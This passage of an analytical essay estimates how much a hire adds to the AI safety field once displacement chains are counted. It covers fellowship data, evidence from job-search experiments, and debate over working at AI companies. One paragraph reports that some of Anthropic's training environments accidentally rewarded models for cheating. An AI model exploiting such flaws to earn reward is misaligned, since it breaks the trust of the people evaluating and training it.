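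To test this, Crépon and colleagues separated out areas with above-average unemployment and, within them, people who became eligible between April and July 2008 and were looking for work as the recession took hold. Unemployment in these weak markets was 11.0%, against 8.2% in the rest of the sample. People without an offer lost significantly in the weak markets, but elsewhere they found no displacement. The difference between the weak markets and the rest was statistically significant for stable jobs but not for fixed-term contracts alone.

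The researchers also considered whether differences between agencies in depressed areas and those elsewhere, or a change in all the agencies' methods over the year, could explain the result. But the losses were concentrated in depressed areas during the later months, as the theory predicts, rather than spread across those areas throughout the experiment or across all areas in the later months.

In terms of the chain model, one more hire seems to add almost nobody in the weak markets, while most of the gain seems to be real in the others. The results again span nearly the whole range from zero to one, but they are now tied to how many suitable people are competing for each opening, which an observer can check.

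The unemployment rate won't show displacement in AI safety. A French graduate who lost out was usually still looking for work in the same area, so the survey could count him. Daniel can leave the field for a software company and never appear in the unemployment figures. AI safety could therefore look like a strong market with no unemployment even if most of the people it turned away had given up on it. Better measures would be the number of qualified applicants per post and what the rejected ones do next.

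### Why other studies disagree

Earlier research on displacement gave mixed results. Crépon and colleagues cite a 2011 analysis by Gautier, Muller and colleagues of a Danish experiment in which officials gave job search help to randomly chosen people in some counties. Gautier and colleagues compared people in those counties who weren't chosen with job seekers in similar counties outside the experiment. Those who weren't chosen seemed to do substantially worse.

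The weakness is that people were randomly assigned to get help within each county, but the participating counties were not randomly chosen. If a large employer in one of those counties had stopped hiring at about the same time, people there who got no help would have done worse even if the program had displaced no one. The French researchers avoided this problem by also randomizing the share of people who got help in each area.

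Three of the other studies they cite also lack that second randomization:

- Blundell and colleagues (2004) looked at a British program for unemployed young people. Ineligible people in the areas it covered did not do significantly worse than those in other areas.
- Ferracci and colleagues (2010) found that a French training program helped each participant less in places where more people took part, which may be a sign of displacement.
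- Pallais (2010) studied workers who got a short job through an online marketplace, and found little evidence that others lost work as a result.

These results may differ partly because some employers could add work more easily than others. Someone hiring online can probably post another small task more easily than a nonprofit can raise money for another salary. AI companies with large budgets might respond more like the online employers than institutes with a fixed headcount would. But a safety team may have its own hiring limit, even at a company with a large budget.

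### Helping applicants or paying for posts

Housing policy offers a useful parallel. MHCLG warns that helping people buy homes tends to cause more displacement than helping builders build them, because helping buyers adds no homes at first. More homes come later only if higher prices lead builders to build them. The ministry's rules of thumb put only policies that help buyers in the lowest band, where at most a quarter of the apparent benefit is additional. The highest band, above three quarters, is for policies that increase the supply of homes when there is good evidence that those homes wouldn't otherwise exist.

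If a fellowship that helps people compete for AI safety jobs is like help for buyers, and a grant for a new post is like help for builders, this suggests that grants for posts should usually add more people to the field than fellowships do. But if the only suitable candidate for a new post already works on another safety team, the grant starts a vacancy chain, and the field grows only if a newcomer eventually fills the last opening.

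MHCLG expects housing schemes to cause more displacement in a boom, when they compete with other projects for the same resources. The French program caused more displacement in a slump. The two are consistent because helping applicants causes the most displacement when jobs are scarce, while creating jobs does so when workers are scarce.

AI safety could be short of jobs at one level of experience and short of qualified people at another. If twenty capable fellows are competing for five junior posts, a sixth post adds someone to the field, while a twenty-first fellow probably doesn't. If three teams each need an experienced research lead and only two people could do the job, a fourth such post adds nobody, but training a third lead adds one person. These shortages may also change over time. The French program stayed the same, but it began to displace people noticeably in the depressed areas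 once the recession arrived. In a fast-growing field, an estimate of displacement from one year's hiring could be out of date by the next.

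## Where do AI safety hires come from, and where do runners-up go?

There are some figures on how many people compete for each AI safety job, and many of those figures come from a single training program. There is very little data on what the unsuccessful candidates do next.

### How many people and jobs there are

The most detailed public count is *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, an EA Forum post from September 2025. Its author found organizations with an AI research tool, visited their websites and estimated that they had about 1,100 full-time staff working on AI safety. Roughly 600 did technical work, at 70 organizations, and 500 did policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, at 45. The author had estimated 400 people in 2022. A curve fitted to the technical figures since 2010 shows annual growth of 21% in staff and 24% in organizations.

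The list is rough. Apart Research appears on it twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in another. A commenter who works at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought only about a quarter of the Centre's 25 listed staff should be on the list. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, where the list has 30. The biggest error is probably an undercount, because the method counts people at organizations that present themselves as working on AI safety and misses academics who do similar research under another name. Ryan Kidd, who runs a large research fellowship called MATS, has put the field at 2,000 to 4,000 full-time workers, though he didn't explain how he reached that estimate.

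If the whole field grows by 21% a year, it adds about 230 jobs a year on the smaller count and 840 on Kidd's highest figure. Even 840 would be less than one new job for every two of the 2,000 to 2,500 fellows expected to graduate in 2026. Jobs also open when people leave the field, but nobody has measured how often they do. Some fellows go back to a degree or start a second fellowship, so not all of them are looking for jobs at the same time. Still, the gap is large enough that many people in Daniel's position must be missing out.

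A growing field doesn't necessarily have many added positions. MATS's *Recruiting Lead*, a job advertisement, describes a plan to fill more than 40 full-time posts within a year and double the organization's size. If MATS has the money and plenty of good applicants, it will fill those posts whether or not Daniel is available, so they aren't added positions.

### Applicants for each opening

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) pairs about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. In an analysis of its own selection process, MATS (2026) reports about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 program. It made about 120 offers, or one for every 18 applicants, and put another 63 people on a waiting list, so a replacement was ready if a fellow dropped out. Kidd says MATS hires about 2% of applicants for its own operations jobs, which makes those jobs even more competitive than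 the fellowship.

These ratios include people who had no chance. A comment on a post by Jen, a community organizer in San Francisco, is a better sign of real competition. The commenter said their organization had recently turned down candidates with both exceptional talent and exceptional persistence, when either used to be enough.

Yet employers say they struggle to hire. The best explanation comes from MATS, which interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. Many organizations lacked senior researchers who could supervise others. Each senior person can supervise only a few beginners well, so a team may not create another junior post even if it has the money. Instead, it looks for someone who can work almost alone from the start, and few applicants can. At some larger organizations, headcount limits stopped teams from growing even when they had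 the capacity to.

Job advertisements are consistent with the interviews. On 17 June 2026, AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) collected 69 open roles directly from the hiring systems of eight AI safety organizations. Only 6% (about four) were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. Only 11 roles stated a minimum amount of experience, and the median was four years. The sample covers one day at eight organizations and misses senior hiring done without an advertisement, which is common. A snapshot also overstates the share of jobs that are hard to fill. If a senior post takes six months to fill and a junior one takes one month, the senior post is six times as likely to be open on any given day.

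No public dataset records how long AI safety posts stay open or how many of them employers give up on filling. These figures would be the most direct evidence about jobs that would have stayed empty, and employers could supply them from their own records.

### Where employers find people

Hiring managers told MATS that the strongest point in a candidate's favor is having worked with a colleague the managers trust. This counts for more than credentials, interviews or publications, because a bad hire uses up scarce supervision. Fellowships give employers similar evidence, since a mentor watches each fellow for months. For jobs that turn safety research into working products, AI companies mostly pick engineers who already work there and know the systems.

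Personal recommendations favor people who are already in the field. In the comments on *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026), hiring manager Ben West considers asking people he knows well for referrals, but admits this would keep him from hiring outside his circle. Another commenter calls the result "musical chairs", with the same people swapping jobs between the same organizations.

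There is no count of how many hires come from fellowships, universities, companies or other safety organizations, so nobody can estimate p, the chance that filling one job in the field opens another. But growth limits how high p can be. Suppose a field starts the year with 100 people and ends it with 121, after 5 have left, so employers must have brought in 26 newcomers. If another 15 people changed employers within the field, then 15 of the year's 41 hires, or 37%, came from inside. Even if employers refilled every job those 15 people left, p would be 0.37 and the average vacancy chain would have 1.6 vacancies. The figures for leaving and moving are invented, but most hires can't come from inside a field that grows this fast unless people change jobs very often. Senior posts, taken alone, could still be filled mostly from inside.

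### What fellowships report about their alumni

Most fellowships publish a placement rate. MATS says about 80% of the alumni among its 446 fellows work in AI safety or security, and around 10% have co-founded startups. LASR Labs reports 90%, the Talos Fellowship reports 70% (58 of 83 people), and BlueDot Impact says 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months. The last three figures come from Thomas-Walters's *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026), an audit of what 17 programs have published. She found LASR's figure only in recruitment posts and Talos's only in a donation appeal. BlueDot doesn't define an impactful role.

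Rates as high as 80% can't hold for fellowships in general. If 80% of 2,000 fellows joined the field in one year, those 1,600 people would expand a field of 4,000 by 40% and one of 1,100 by 145%. This leaves three possibilities, all plausible: most programs do much worse than MATS, their figures include people who were already in the field, or the field is much larger than anyone has counted.

Placement rates also don't account for deadweight or displacement. None of the 17 programs has published a comparison group or followed up with the applicants it rejected, and only two give a response rate for the survey behind their claims. Some programs ask alumni whether they would have got there anyway. But Thomas-Walters found no program with evidence on whether the employer would otherwise have hired someone equally good. Getting that evidence would mean asking employers. The closest was 80,000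 Hours, which noted that in 15 of its headhunting placements the organization hired a candidate it wasn't otherwise considering, though this doesn't show that the jobs would have stayed empty.

In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend. Only 46% of those invited responded, so the true share could be anywhere from 14% to 68%. Thomas-Walters suspects that people this motivated would have entered the field anyway. But the answer measures how much people wanted to do AI safety research, and many people who want to do it can't find a job.

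In the same discussion, Kidd replies that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into the field sooner, not to find people who would never have entered it. He quotes figures in which 10% of alumni said the program brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. If MATS gets Daniel into a job a year early, he may spend that year in a job that Farah would have had. In that case, the field gains only if she finds other work in AI safety during that year, or if he is better at the job.

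In a newer survey, 123 alumni responded in the third quarter of 2025. MATS (2026) warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond. The survey's breakdown by type of employer isn't usable, since it puts 94% of one cohort at AI safety organizations and 100% of the same cohort at frontier AI companies. When asked what MATS did for them, respondents mentioned better skills 32 times, a stronger résumé 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a reference from a mentor 21 times. Better skills improve a person's work wherever they end up. A stronger résumé mostly moves them ahead of other applicants, although it can also help an employer choose well.

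### What happens to people who are turned down

Some runners-up apply again. About 26% of the people who applied to MATS for summer 2026 had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026). Mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants as candidates, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. Returning applicants made up 46% of the people mentors ranked (86 of 188).

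So people often reapply after a rejection, and many are strong candidates later. But these figures cover only those who reapplied. MATS didn't ask which earlier cohort they had applied to, and it hasn't reported how many rejected applicants never reapplied. Those who had improved, or had come close the first time, were probably more likely to reapply.

Some evidence also suggests that applicants who narrowly miss out are about as good as those who get in. MATS compared fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them. In three cohorts, the applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. Scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did. Mentors rated only the people MATS had admitted, which weakens this evidence. Those people had all passed the same screen, so differences in their applications would predict little even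 if the screen worked well.

Thomas-Walters cites a second piece of evidence that doesn't depend on one program's screening: a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers. The ratings compare, on a ten-point scale, how promising each person seemed at first with how promising they seemed later. The average barely changed, but individual ratings typically moved by more than a point, and one of the two strongest performers had at first seemed "below average". An employer choosing between Ruth and Daniel at the start of their careers could easily rank them in the wrong order.

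Rejected applicants often have to leave the field, at least for a while. Someone rejected by Google can usually work for another large technology company, but Kidd doubts that AI safety is big enough to offer a similar second choice. He thinks the best option for many rejected applicants is a doctorate in computer science or an ordinary technology job. Those who do a doctorate may return to the field after five years.

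People who do neither research nor policy seem to have a harder time. Emily Marais, a web designer, spent six months treating her paid work as a side project. She redesigned one AI safety website and rebuilt another as a volunteer, and by June 2026 she had promising leads but no paid contract. Karen Maria Alston, who was attempting a similar move, replied that she had seen talented professionals spend months preparing and then leave for other sectors. One of her mentors needed an income and so was leaving. These few accounts come from a discussion that would attract people frustrated with the process, so they show that people leave but not how often.

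Marais's case also shows that a person can do useful work for the field without getting a job in it. If nobody else would have redesigned those websites, her volunteering is like an added position, except that it lasts only as long as she can support herself with savings or other clients.

Better rejection letters might keep some people in the field. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) provides templates that direct rejected applicants to other opportunities and ways to improve their skills. These letters add to the field only if they lead someone to work that would otherwise have gone undone. If they only send applicants to other crowded programs, they lengthen the displacement chain.

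No one has published a study of where runners-up for AI safety jobs went, as opposed to runners-up for fellowships. An employer could do a small one in an afternoon by looking up where its last twenty finalists work now.

### Moves that are on record

Jen gives three examples of people who left large technology companies. A software engineer at Amazon went through a BlueDot incubator and joined Andon Labs. A software engineer at Google became a research fellow working with Redwood Research, a nonprofit. Jen herself left a product operations job at Google to build the AI safety community. None of these moves opened a vacancy in AI safety. Jen doesn't mention who took their old jobs, or who else might have joined Andon Labs or worked with Redwood.

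People also move the other way. In the 2024 survey, MATS found alumni on the team at Anthropic that does pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. One of them described the job as a mixture of alignment and pretraining, which makes it hard to say whether that person has left the field. (Whether such moves do harm is a separate question from whether they count as exits.)

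Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models, is the clearest case of added positions. Its founder, Marius Hobbhahn, went through MATS and has said that Apollo would not exist without it. The 2025 count of the field lists 19 people at Apollo. Some of them would otherwise have held other safety jobs, so not all 19 are extra workers, but each of those jobs became available to somebody else.

Posts can also disappear. In the same count, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has ten technical researchers until 2024 and five people doing advocacy from then on. Whoever left those research posts started no vacancy chain, because the jobs no longer existed.

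None of these records names a successor. Chains linking an AI company, a nonprofit and a government institute, like the ones that start with Ruth, may well have happened many times, but no published source traces one from start to finish.

The largest documented move took place inside Anthropic, which began a company-wide effort to strengthen its security in early April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved from pretraining and reinforcement learning to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

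For comparison, the 2025 count lists 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, although much of the transferred engineers' work wasn't safety research. Anthropic doesn't mention hiring replacements. Its product teams instead stopped developing most new features, so the vacancies mostly went unfilled until the engineers came back. It seems unlikely that the company could have recruited 150 outside engineers in a few weeks, so the transfer probably displaced few job seekers.

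If Ruth turns down a security job at Anthropic, the company might hire Daniel, leave the job empty, or move an engineer from a product team. The single comparison leaves out this last option. If the company would have moved an engineer, Ruth's acceptance adds nobody to the security team, and the world gains that engineer's work on product features.

### When AI agents can do part of the job

When a post was empty, its work used to go undone unless colleagues took it on. Employers can now give some of that work to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. If agents can do most of it, filling the post achieves less than it seems to.

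The hiring managers whom MATS interviewed expected AI coding tools to affect beginners first. Some teams at leading AI companies said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and were moving toward agents that build whole features on their own. Experienced engineers got much more out of these tools because they noticed and corrected badly designed code, while junior engineers often accepted code that somebody later had to rewrite. Organizations expected to need fewer junior engineers for technical execution within two to five years, and more people with good judgment about what to work on.

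In an account of its training process, Anthropic says it trains its models in simulated environments, some of which accidentally reward cheating. An automated system reviewed every environment, but a person had to decide what to do about each one it flagged. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and in April it stopped changing them for about a month to rebuild the process. Reviewers also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. Automation did a task that would once have taken many people, but it left the company short of people who could judge the results.

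Both accounts are self-reported, and Anthropic sells the models it describes using. Neither compares a team that filled a post with one that left it empty and used agents. The interviews are from late 2025, which is old for evidence about what AI agents can do.

Suppose a colleague at Ruth's nonprofit, using agents, could produce four of the ten results expected from a vacant engineering post. Filling the post would then add only six. If the vacancy is for a research lead who would direct the agents, leaving it empty may lose more results than it used to, because the agents also have less to do. Neither change affects the chain formula's result, since the formula counts people rather than what they produce. Agents could also reduce the number of added positions if a funder with money to spare pays for more computing power instead of a job for Daniel.

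### Rough ranges

The ranges below are estimates based on judgment, and the true values could lie outside them. The rest of the displaced people take jobs that someone else would have had.

| Type of job | Jobs that would have stayed empty | Displaced people who take added positions | Displaced people who exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior research | 0–10% | 5–20% | 20–60% |
| Senior research and research management | 30–70% | 30–60% | 5–20% |
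| Operations, communications and other general roles | 5–30% | 5–20% | 30–60% |

Few junior research jobs would stay empty, because employers already turn down good candidates. A tenth of MATS alumni co-founded startups, and the range for added positions starts from that share. Runners-up probably start fewer organizations than successful fellows, but some win grants or get short contracts. A fifth of MATS alumni don't work in AI safety, and the lower limit for exits comes from that share, since rejected candidates presumably leave at least as often. The upper limit reflects how few new jobs there are relative to the number of fellows.

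A senior runner-up usually has a job already. If Owen isn't hired as a research lead at the nonprofit, he can stay in his current job. That job then counts as an added position if his employer could not have replaced him, which is quite likely when senior people are scarce. The ranges for empty jobs and added positions are therefore similar in that row. Both ranges are based on interviews in which employers described a shortage, and employers have a reason to emphasize a shortage when they talk to an organization that trains candidates for them.

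The last row is the least certain. Employers complain that they can't find good generalists, but applicants describe months of unpaid work and no offers. One commenter under Marais's post concluded that the shortage must be of highly skilled generalists. If so, this row should be split into two rows that look like the ones above it.

If the person hired comes from outside the field, the chain formula with these ranges gives a net gain of roughly 0.1 to 0.55 people for a junior research hire, 0.1 to 0.6 for a general role and 0.7 to nearly 1 for a senior one.

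The senior figure may still be too low, because the formula assumes that a hire can't create other jobs. If a team has money for salaries but too few supervisors to grow, a new research lead who can supervise three beginners lets it hire three more people. But if the lead comes from another safety team, three beginners there may be left without a supervisor.

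## What if displaced candidates have other priorities or take harmful jobs?

The analysis so far gives a result the same weight wherever it occurs in the chain. But Ruth may care less about the work Daniel, Farah or Mei goes on to do than about her own, and she may think some of it makes AI more dangerous.

### Why later moves might count for less

St Jules (2020) argues in *Replaceability with differing priorities* that people should discount each later move in a displacement chain more than the one before. Ruth applied to the nonprofit because she thinks testing AI models is especially important. Daniel applied for the same job, so he probably agrees with her to some extent. Farah competed with Daniel for a different job, which suggests that she has something in common with him but is weaker evidence of what she has in common with Ruth. With each step, the displaced person's priorities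 are likely to be closer to the community's average and further from Ruth's. St Jules calls this regression toward the mean. He also expects people further along the chain to be less altruistic.

In his example, you and 10% of the effective altruism community rank one cause above all others. Far enough down the chain, a displaced person's work might be worth only about a tenth as much to you as the same amount of work on that cause. He treats a tenth as the minimum for chains that stay within the community. The value would be exactly a tenth if the other 90% worked on things you consider worthless. If you think their work is a fifth as valuable as work on your cause, the value is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28.

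The commenter antimonyanthony thought the multiplier should be well above 0.1, because someone who applies for the same job as you probably has a next-best option that you also value. St Jules agreed that this might be true of the displaced person's next job. But that move may achieve little if somebody else would have filled the job, and the multiplier for later moves still falls toward 0.1.

Both points fit into one formula. Let k be the number of people displaced so far, and suppose that whatever part of the weight lies above 0.1 halves at each step:

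weight = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5ᵏ

The halving rate is invented. The table applies it to the chain from the worked example, in the version where Mei ends up in an added position worth 5.

| Move | Before the discount | Weight | After the discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth replaces Daniel at the nonprofit | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Daniel replaces Farah at the institute | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Farah replaces Mei at the think tank | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
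| Mei takes an added position | 3.5 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| Total | 5.4 | | 2.17 |

The discount removes 60% of the total. If Mei drops out instead, the discount removes only a quarter, taking the total from 1.9 to 1.4, because more than half of the 1.9 came from Ruth's own job. Who takes the added position also matters now, though it made almost no difference before. The total is 3.5 if Daniel takes the position straight away and 2.2 if Mei takes it at the end.

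St Jules's answer to the commenter is therefore weaker when chains are short. In the chain model's main example, where half of displaced people displace someone else, half of the added positions go to the first person displaced, who is the most likely to agree with Ruth. With the same weights, the expected gain falls from 0.52 people to the equivalent of 0.33. It would be 0.38 if every chain stopped after one displaced person, and 0.28 if chains displaced five people on average.

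St Jules concludes that people with unusual priorities should prefer options whose main effect comes early, such as a job that would otherwise stay empty, or earning to give. If the other applicants have very different priorities from yours, it might even be better to let one of them have the job. He thinks this applies most to jobs that serve every cause, such as community building.

Donating doesn't avoid the problem entirely. As antimonyanthony pointed out, if you fill most of a charity's funding gap, its other donors may give to causes you care less about. St Jules thought this effect was negligible for causes still short of money. He also pointed out that experience stays with the employee, which is a reason to take the job. If Ruth lets Daniel have the job, he may later use what he learned on something she doesn't consider important.

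St Jules notes an odd implication of the argument. In theory, you could apply to the organizations you value least to push their best applicants toward work you value more. He rejects this because it would probably not be the most effective option, and because you would have to mislead the employer.

### Treating like-minded people as one team

In a 2017 talk, Todd encouraged people to think of the effective altruism community as a team. If you help someone who shares your values do more good, you have furthered your own aims, and they owe you nothing in return. On this view, you don't need to subtract anything from your impact when you displace a colleague. The chain ends either at a job that would have stayed empty or at the best role nobody has taken yet, so at worst you have added a person to that role.

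Todd and St Jules disagree less than it seems. Todd said you can mostly ignore what happens to a displaced person who doesn't care about doing good, as in an ordinary corporate job. That amounts to giving their later work a weight of zero, while his team argument gives a weight close to one. The open question is how much the people in a particular chain agree with one another.

*Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* limits its advice in a similar way. It excludes earning to give, because the next candidate probably wouldn't donate much, and careers such as party politics, where the next candidate may want the opposite of what you want. The advice is mainly for charity staff and for civil servants doing uncontroversial work like improving public health.

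People in AI safety share some priorities and disagree about others. Nearly all of them would welcome a better test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, so if Ruth displaces Daniel into that kind of work, a weight close to one seems right. But they disagree about whether to work at AI companies or campaign to stop them, and on that question Ruth and Daniel could disagree as much as members of rival parties.

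A team also needs people to respond to one another. A physician who was thinking of retraining for AI safety replied to Todd's talk with a story about Ann and Ben, who have each trained for a cause the other considers a thousand times more urgent. By both their standards, it would be better if both stayed than if both retrained. But Ann can't make Ben stay by staying herself, so she does better by retraining whatever he does, and the same is true for him. The team argument is therefore stronger for two colleagues who can talk than for Ruth and an applicant she has never met.

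### When one move does harm

If Ruth thinks Daniel's next job is harmful, she gives it a negative weight. Suppose that after the nonprofit turns him down, he joins an AI company's capabilities team, which makes AI systems more powerful. Ruth believes this work leaves less time to make AI safe, so she gives the job a weight of −5. As before, she multiplies the weight by the ability of the person who does the job, so a more able person does more harm.

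| What Daniel does | Effect at the nonprofit | Effect of Daniel's move | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a job that doesn't affect AI | +1.0 | 0 | +1.0 |
| Takes a capabilities job that someone with an ability of 0.7 would have had | +1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Takes a capabilities job that would have stayed empty | +1.0 | −4.5 | −3.5 |

(The second row assumes that the person Daniel displaces goes on to do something that doesn't affect AI.)

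Ruth does the same work in all three rows, but in the last one the world would be better off if she had not applied. If Daniel would otherwise take a job that doesn't affect AI, even a 22% chance of the last row is enough to cancel the expected benefit of hiring Ruth. Some graduates of safety fellowships work on capabilities, but nobody has measured how often runners-up do.

### The dispute over jobs at AI companies

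People in AI safety disagree about which jobs do more harm than good. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), 80,000 Hours thinks the overwhelming majority of jobs at leading AI companies, including sales and HR, speed up progress toward AI that could transform the world. It advises readers to avoid these jobs unless they strongly trust the company's leadership. It makes an exception for work aimed at specific risks, such as safety research or protecting models from theft, which it thinks can do good even at a company that is making things more dangerous overall.

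The exception isn't clear-cut, because safety research can also speed up AI. Training models on human feedback made them easier to control but also more useful as products. 80,000 Hours guesses that much of this research still reduces risk on balance. When it revised its advice in 2024, it had become more concerned about these jobs because of events over the previous year (Koehler, 2024).

In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt (2024) rejects the exception. He argues that safety researchers can't keep up with the engineers who are making models larger and connecting them to more systems, and that the researchers' methods help companies sell more products. He adds that managers under competitive pressure can move the researchers to other work, and that the researchers' presence makes the company look responsible, which helps it recruit idealistic people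 and lobby politicians. Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours replied that a job at one of these companies, sometimes even outside safety, can be the best next step for some readers.

Derek Shiller, another commenter, asked whether Remmelt wanted the companies to employ no safety researchers or to hire people who were less capable or less worried. Remmelt preferred that they leave posts with almost no influence unfilled. Shiller thought that even someone without influence could monitor the company and report reckless behavior that outsiders would never see. Remmelt called this the crux. If some employees did blow the whistle, he would have some hope that safety staff did more good than harm.

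This disagreement can change the sign of the net effect. Suppose Daniel takes a safety research job at an AI company, and the job would otherwise have stayed empty. Hiring Ruth at the nonprofit then has a net effect of 1 + 4.5 = 5.5 if Daniel's new job is worth 5, but 1 − 4.5 = −3.5 if it is worth −5. Two people could therefore agree about who moves where and still disagree about whether hiring Ruth was a good idea.

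Joe Carlsmith faced this choice when he left Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) suggests that, to a first approximation, employees strengthen whatever their institution is already doing. Joining a harmful company is therefore harmful by default, though a person's own work can do enough good to outweigh this. He believes Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation, but is less sure of this than he would like. He also thinks AI has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future.

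Carlsmith's reasons include the thought that AI development would look worse without Anthropic. He adds that this comparison requires imagining what all of Anthropic's current staff would be doing instead, which is the same question as the one about Daniel, but for a whole company. He also accepts that Anthropic may already employ too much of the field's talent, and that he adds to the problem by joining. If he is right, a safety researcher who turns Anthropic down might do more good elsewhere, even if Anthropic is beneficial.

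### Leaving a harmful job, or taking one to keep someone out

A new hire may also be leaving a harmful job. Suppose Ruth comes to the nonprofit from the capabilities job that she values at −5. If the company doesn't replace her, her leaving prevents all five units of harm. If it hires someone with an ability of 0.9, her leaving prevents only 0.5 units. If her successor has an ability of 1.2, the harm grows by one unit, which cancels the one extra result she produces at the nonprofit compared with Daniel. By this arithmetic, quitting may do little good even if Ruth is right that the work is harmful.

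Counting displacement can even make a harmful job look worth taking. Suppose Ruth takes a capabilities job that Daniel would otherwise have taken. She does 5 units of harm in it, and he would have done 4.5. If Daniel then fills a safety position that would otherwise have stayed empty and does 4.5 units of good, the net effect of Ruth's decision is +4. But most people who apply for capabilities jobs would presumably look for another one. If Daniel finds one that would otherwise have stayed empty and does 4.5 units of harm there, the net effect is −5, the same as if Ruth had displaced nobody.

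80,000 Hours doesn't think replaceability excuses harmful work. A person who gets the offer is probably better at the job than the next candidate, which is bad if the job does harm. High salaries and fast hiring suggest the companies are short of talent, so an extra applicant probably means more of the work gets done. The organization also sees a strong common-sense moral case against doing harmful work yourself, even if someone else would certainly do it, and adding up the results of everyone's jobs leaves this out.

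Joe Rogero, in *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab* (2025), responds to people who think it is better for them to have the job than someone less concerned about safety. He says this assumes that they won't advance capabilities more than the other person would, that they will make a real difference to safety, and that they couldn't do more good outside the company. He grants that the first may be true but disputes the other two, and argues that anyone a leading company would hire for machine-learning research is probably already good enough to do strong research elsewhere. If so, Ruth should compare the company's job with the nonprofit's, and not only ask whether she would do less harm than the next applicant.

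Another defense is that one more person hardly matters. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours noted that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had about 6,000 authors in 2021, so an extra researcher would have increased the total by 1/6,000. The same person might later do much more for safety with the skills and connections gained. 80,000 Hours is wary of this argument because people could use it to justify unethical actions, but doesn't think it is always wrong. The harm also isn't necessarily small just because the share is. One extra person in a safety field of 1,100 to 4,000 people is a share only 1.5 to 5.5 times as large, so the comparison depends mostly on how the harm from a 1% increase in capabilities work compares with the good from a 1% increase in safety work.

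## Can a chain be estimated well enough to use, and who gets the credit?

Someone choosing a job can't trace every move their choice would set off, so a usable estimate has to rely on facts they could learn before accepting an offer, with a rough correction for the rest.

### Todd's replaceability factor

In a 2020 podcast from 80,000 Hours, Todd expressed this correction as a single number:

replaceability factor = net effect / direct impact

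If a doctor's operations save 100 lives, but only 10 more people survive because she became a doctor, her factor is 10%. The name is confusing, as Koehler pointed out, because a person with a factor of 100% isn't replaceable at all. Todd defined it this way so that people could multiply their direct impact by it. He listed four inputs:

- Diminishing returns: the UK already has about 100,000 doctors, so one more achieves less than the average doctor does. In a small organization, an extra person can instead achieve more than average, by letting everyone specialize.
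- Supply and demand: one more willing doctor usually adds less than one doctor to the total.
- Impact that pay doesn't reflect: some surgeons may be much better than colleagues on the same salary.
- Spillovers: a person who misses out on the job does something else, which may also be valuable.

Todd didn't give a formula for combining them, but an invented case shows one way. A surgeon seems to save 100 lives a year. Because of diminishing returns, an extra surgeon of ordinary skill would save only 40. Her arrival adds half a surgeon on average, which saves 20 lives. She also saves 10 more lives than the person who would otherwise have had her post. In the half of cases where she displaces someone, that person goes into research that saves 10 lives, which adds 5 on average. The total is 35 lives out of the apparent 100, so her factor is 35%.

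The inputs affect one another. If her arrival added no surgeons, the 20 would fall to zero, but the spillover would double to 10 because she would always displace someone.

Todd thought the best candidate in a hiring round could plausibly have twice the impact of the marginal one. He expected large gaps at the top even with hundreds of applicants, because ability may follow a lognormal distribution. Under that distribution, a larger pool widens the absolute gap between the top two candidates but lowers the ratio between them. Suppose the median applicant produces one result and about one in six produces at least 2.7. With 10 applicants, the best would typically produce about 4.7 results and the next best 2.7. With 100 applicants, they would produce about 12.3 and 8.6. The gap grows from roughly 2 results to nearly 4, but falls from 42% of the best person's output to 30%.

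### Is a correction of one half close enough?

Todd considered his guess of a 50% correction small compared with the other uncertainties in choosing a career, but his own examples cover a much wider range. He said the number of barristers, a type of lawyer, is fixed in the UK, so on supply and demand alone a new barrister doesn't increase the total. In his example of a fast-growing startup, someone who joins does add one extra worker.

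Ruth's case varies even more. Her direct impact at the nonprofit is 10 throughout, but her net effect has ranged from −4.1 to 5.5, so her factor has ranged from −41% to 55%. It would be 100% if nobody else could have done the nonprofit's job.

These figures are invented, but some measured corrections also remove far more than half of the apparent effect. Only 16% of the French job-search program's apparent effect on stable employment remained after displacement, and the figure for City Challenge's training projects was 20% nationally.

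If the factor were 50% for every job, Ruth could ignore it, because halving the impact of every option wouldn't change which is best. But the factor matters when it differs between jobs. A job with a direct impact of 10 and a factor of 20% adds 2, while one with a direct impact of 5 and a factor of 80% adds 4. Even if Ruth is unsure how valuable the first organization is, and thinks the job's direct impact could be anywhere from 3 to 30, she still has to multiply that impact by 20%.

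Todd's advice partly allows for this, because he recommends jobs in fields that are short of particular skills, where people are harder to replace. That recommendation seems more useful than applying a 50% discount to everything.

### Three shortcuts

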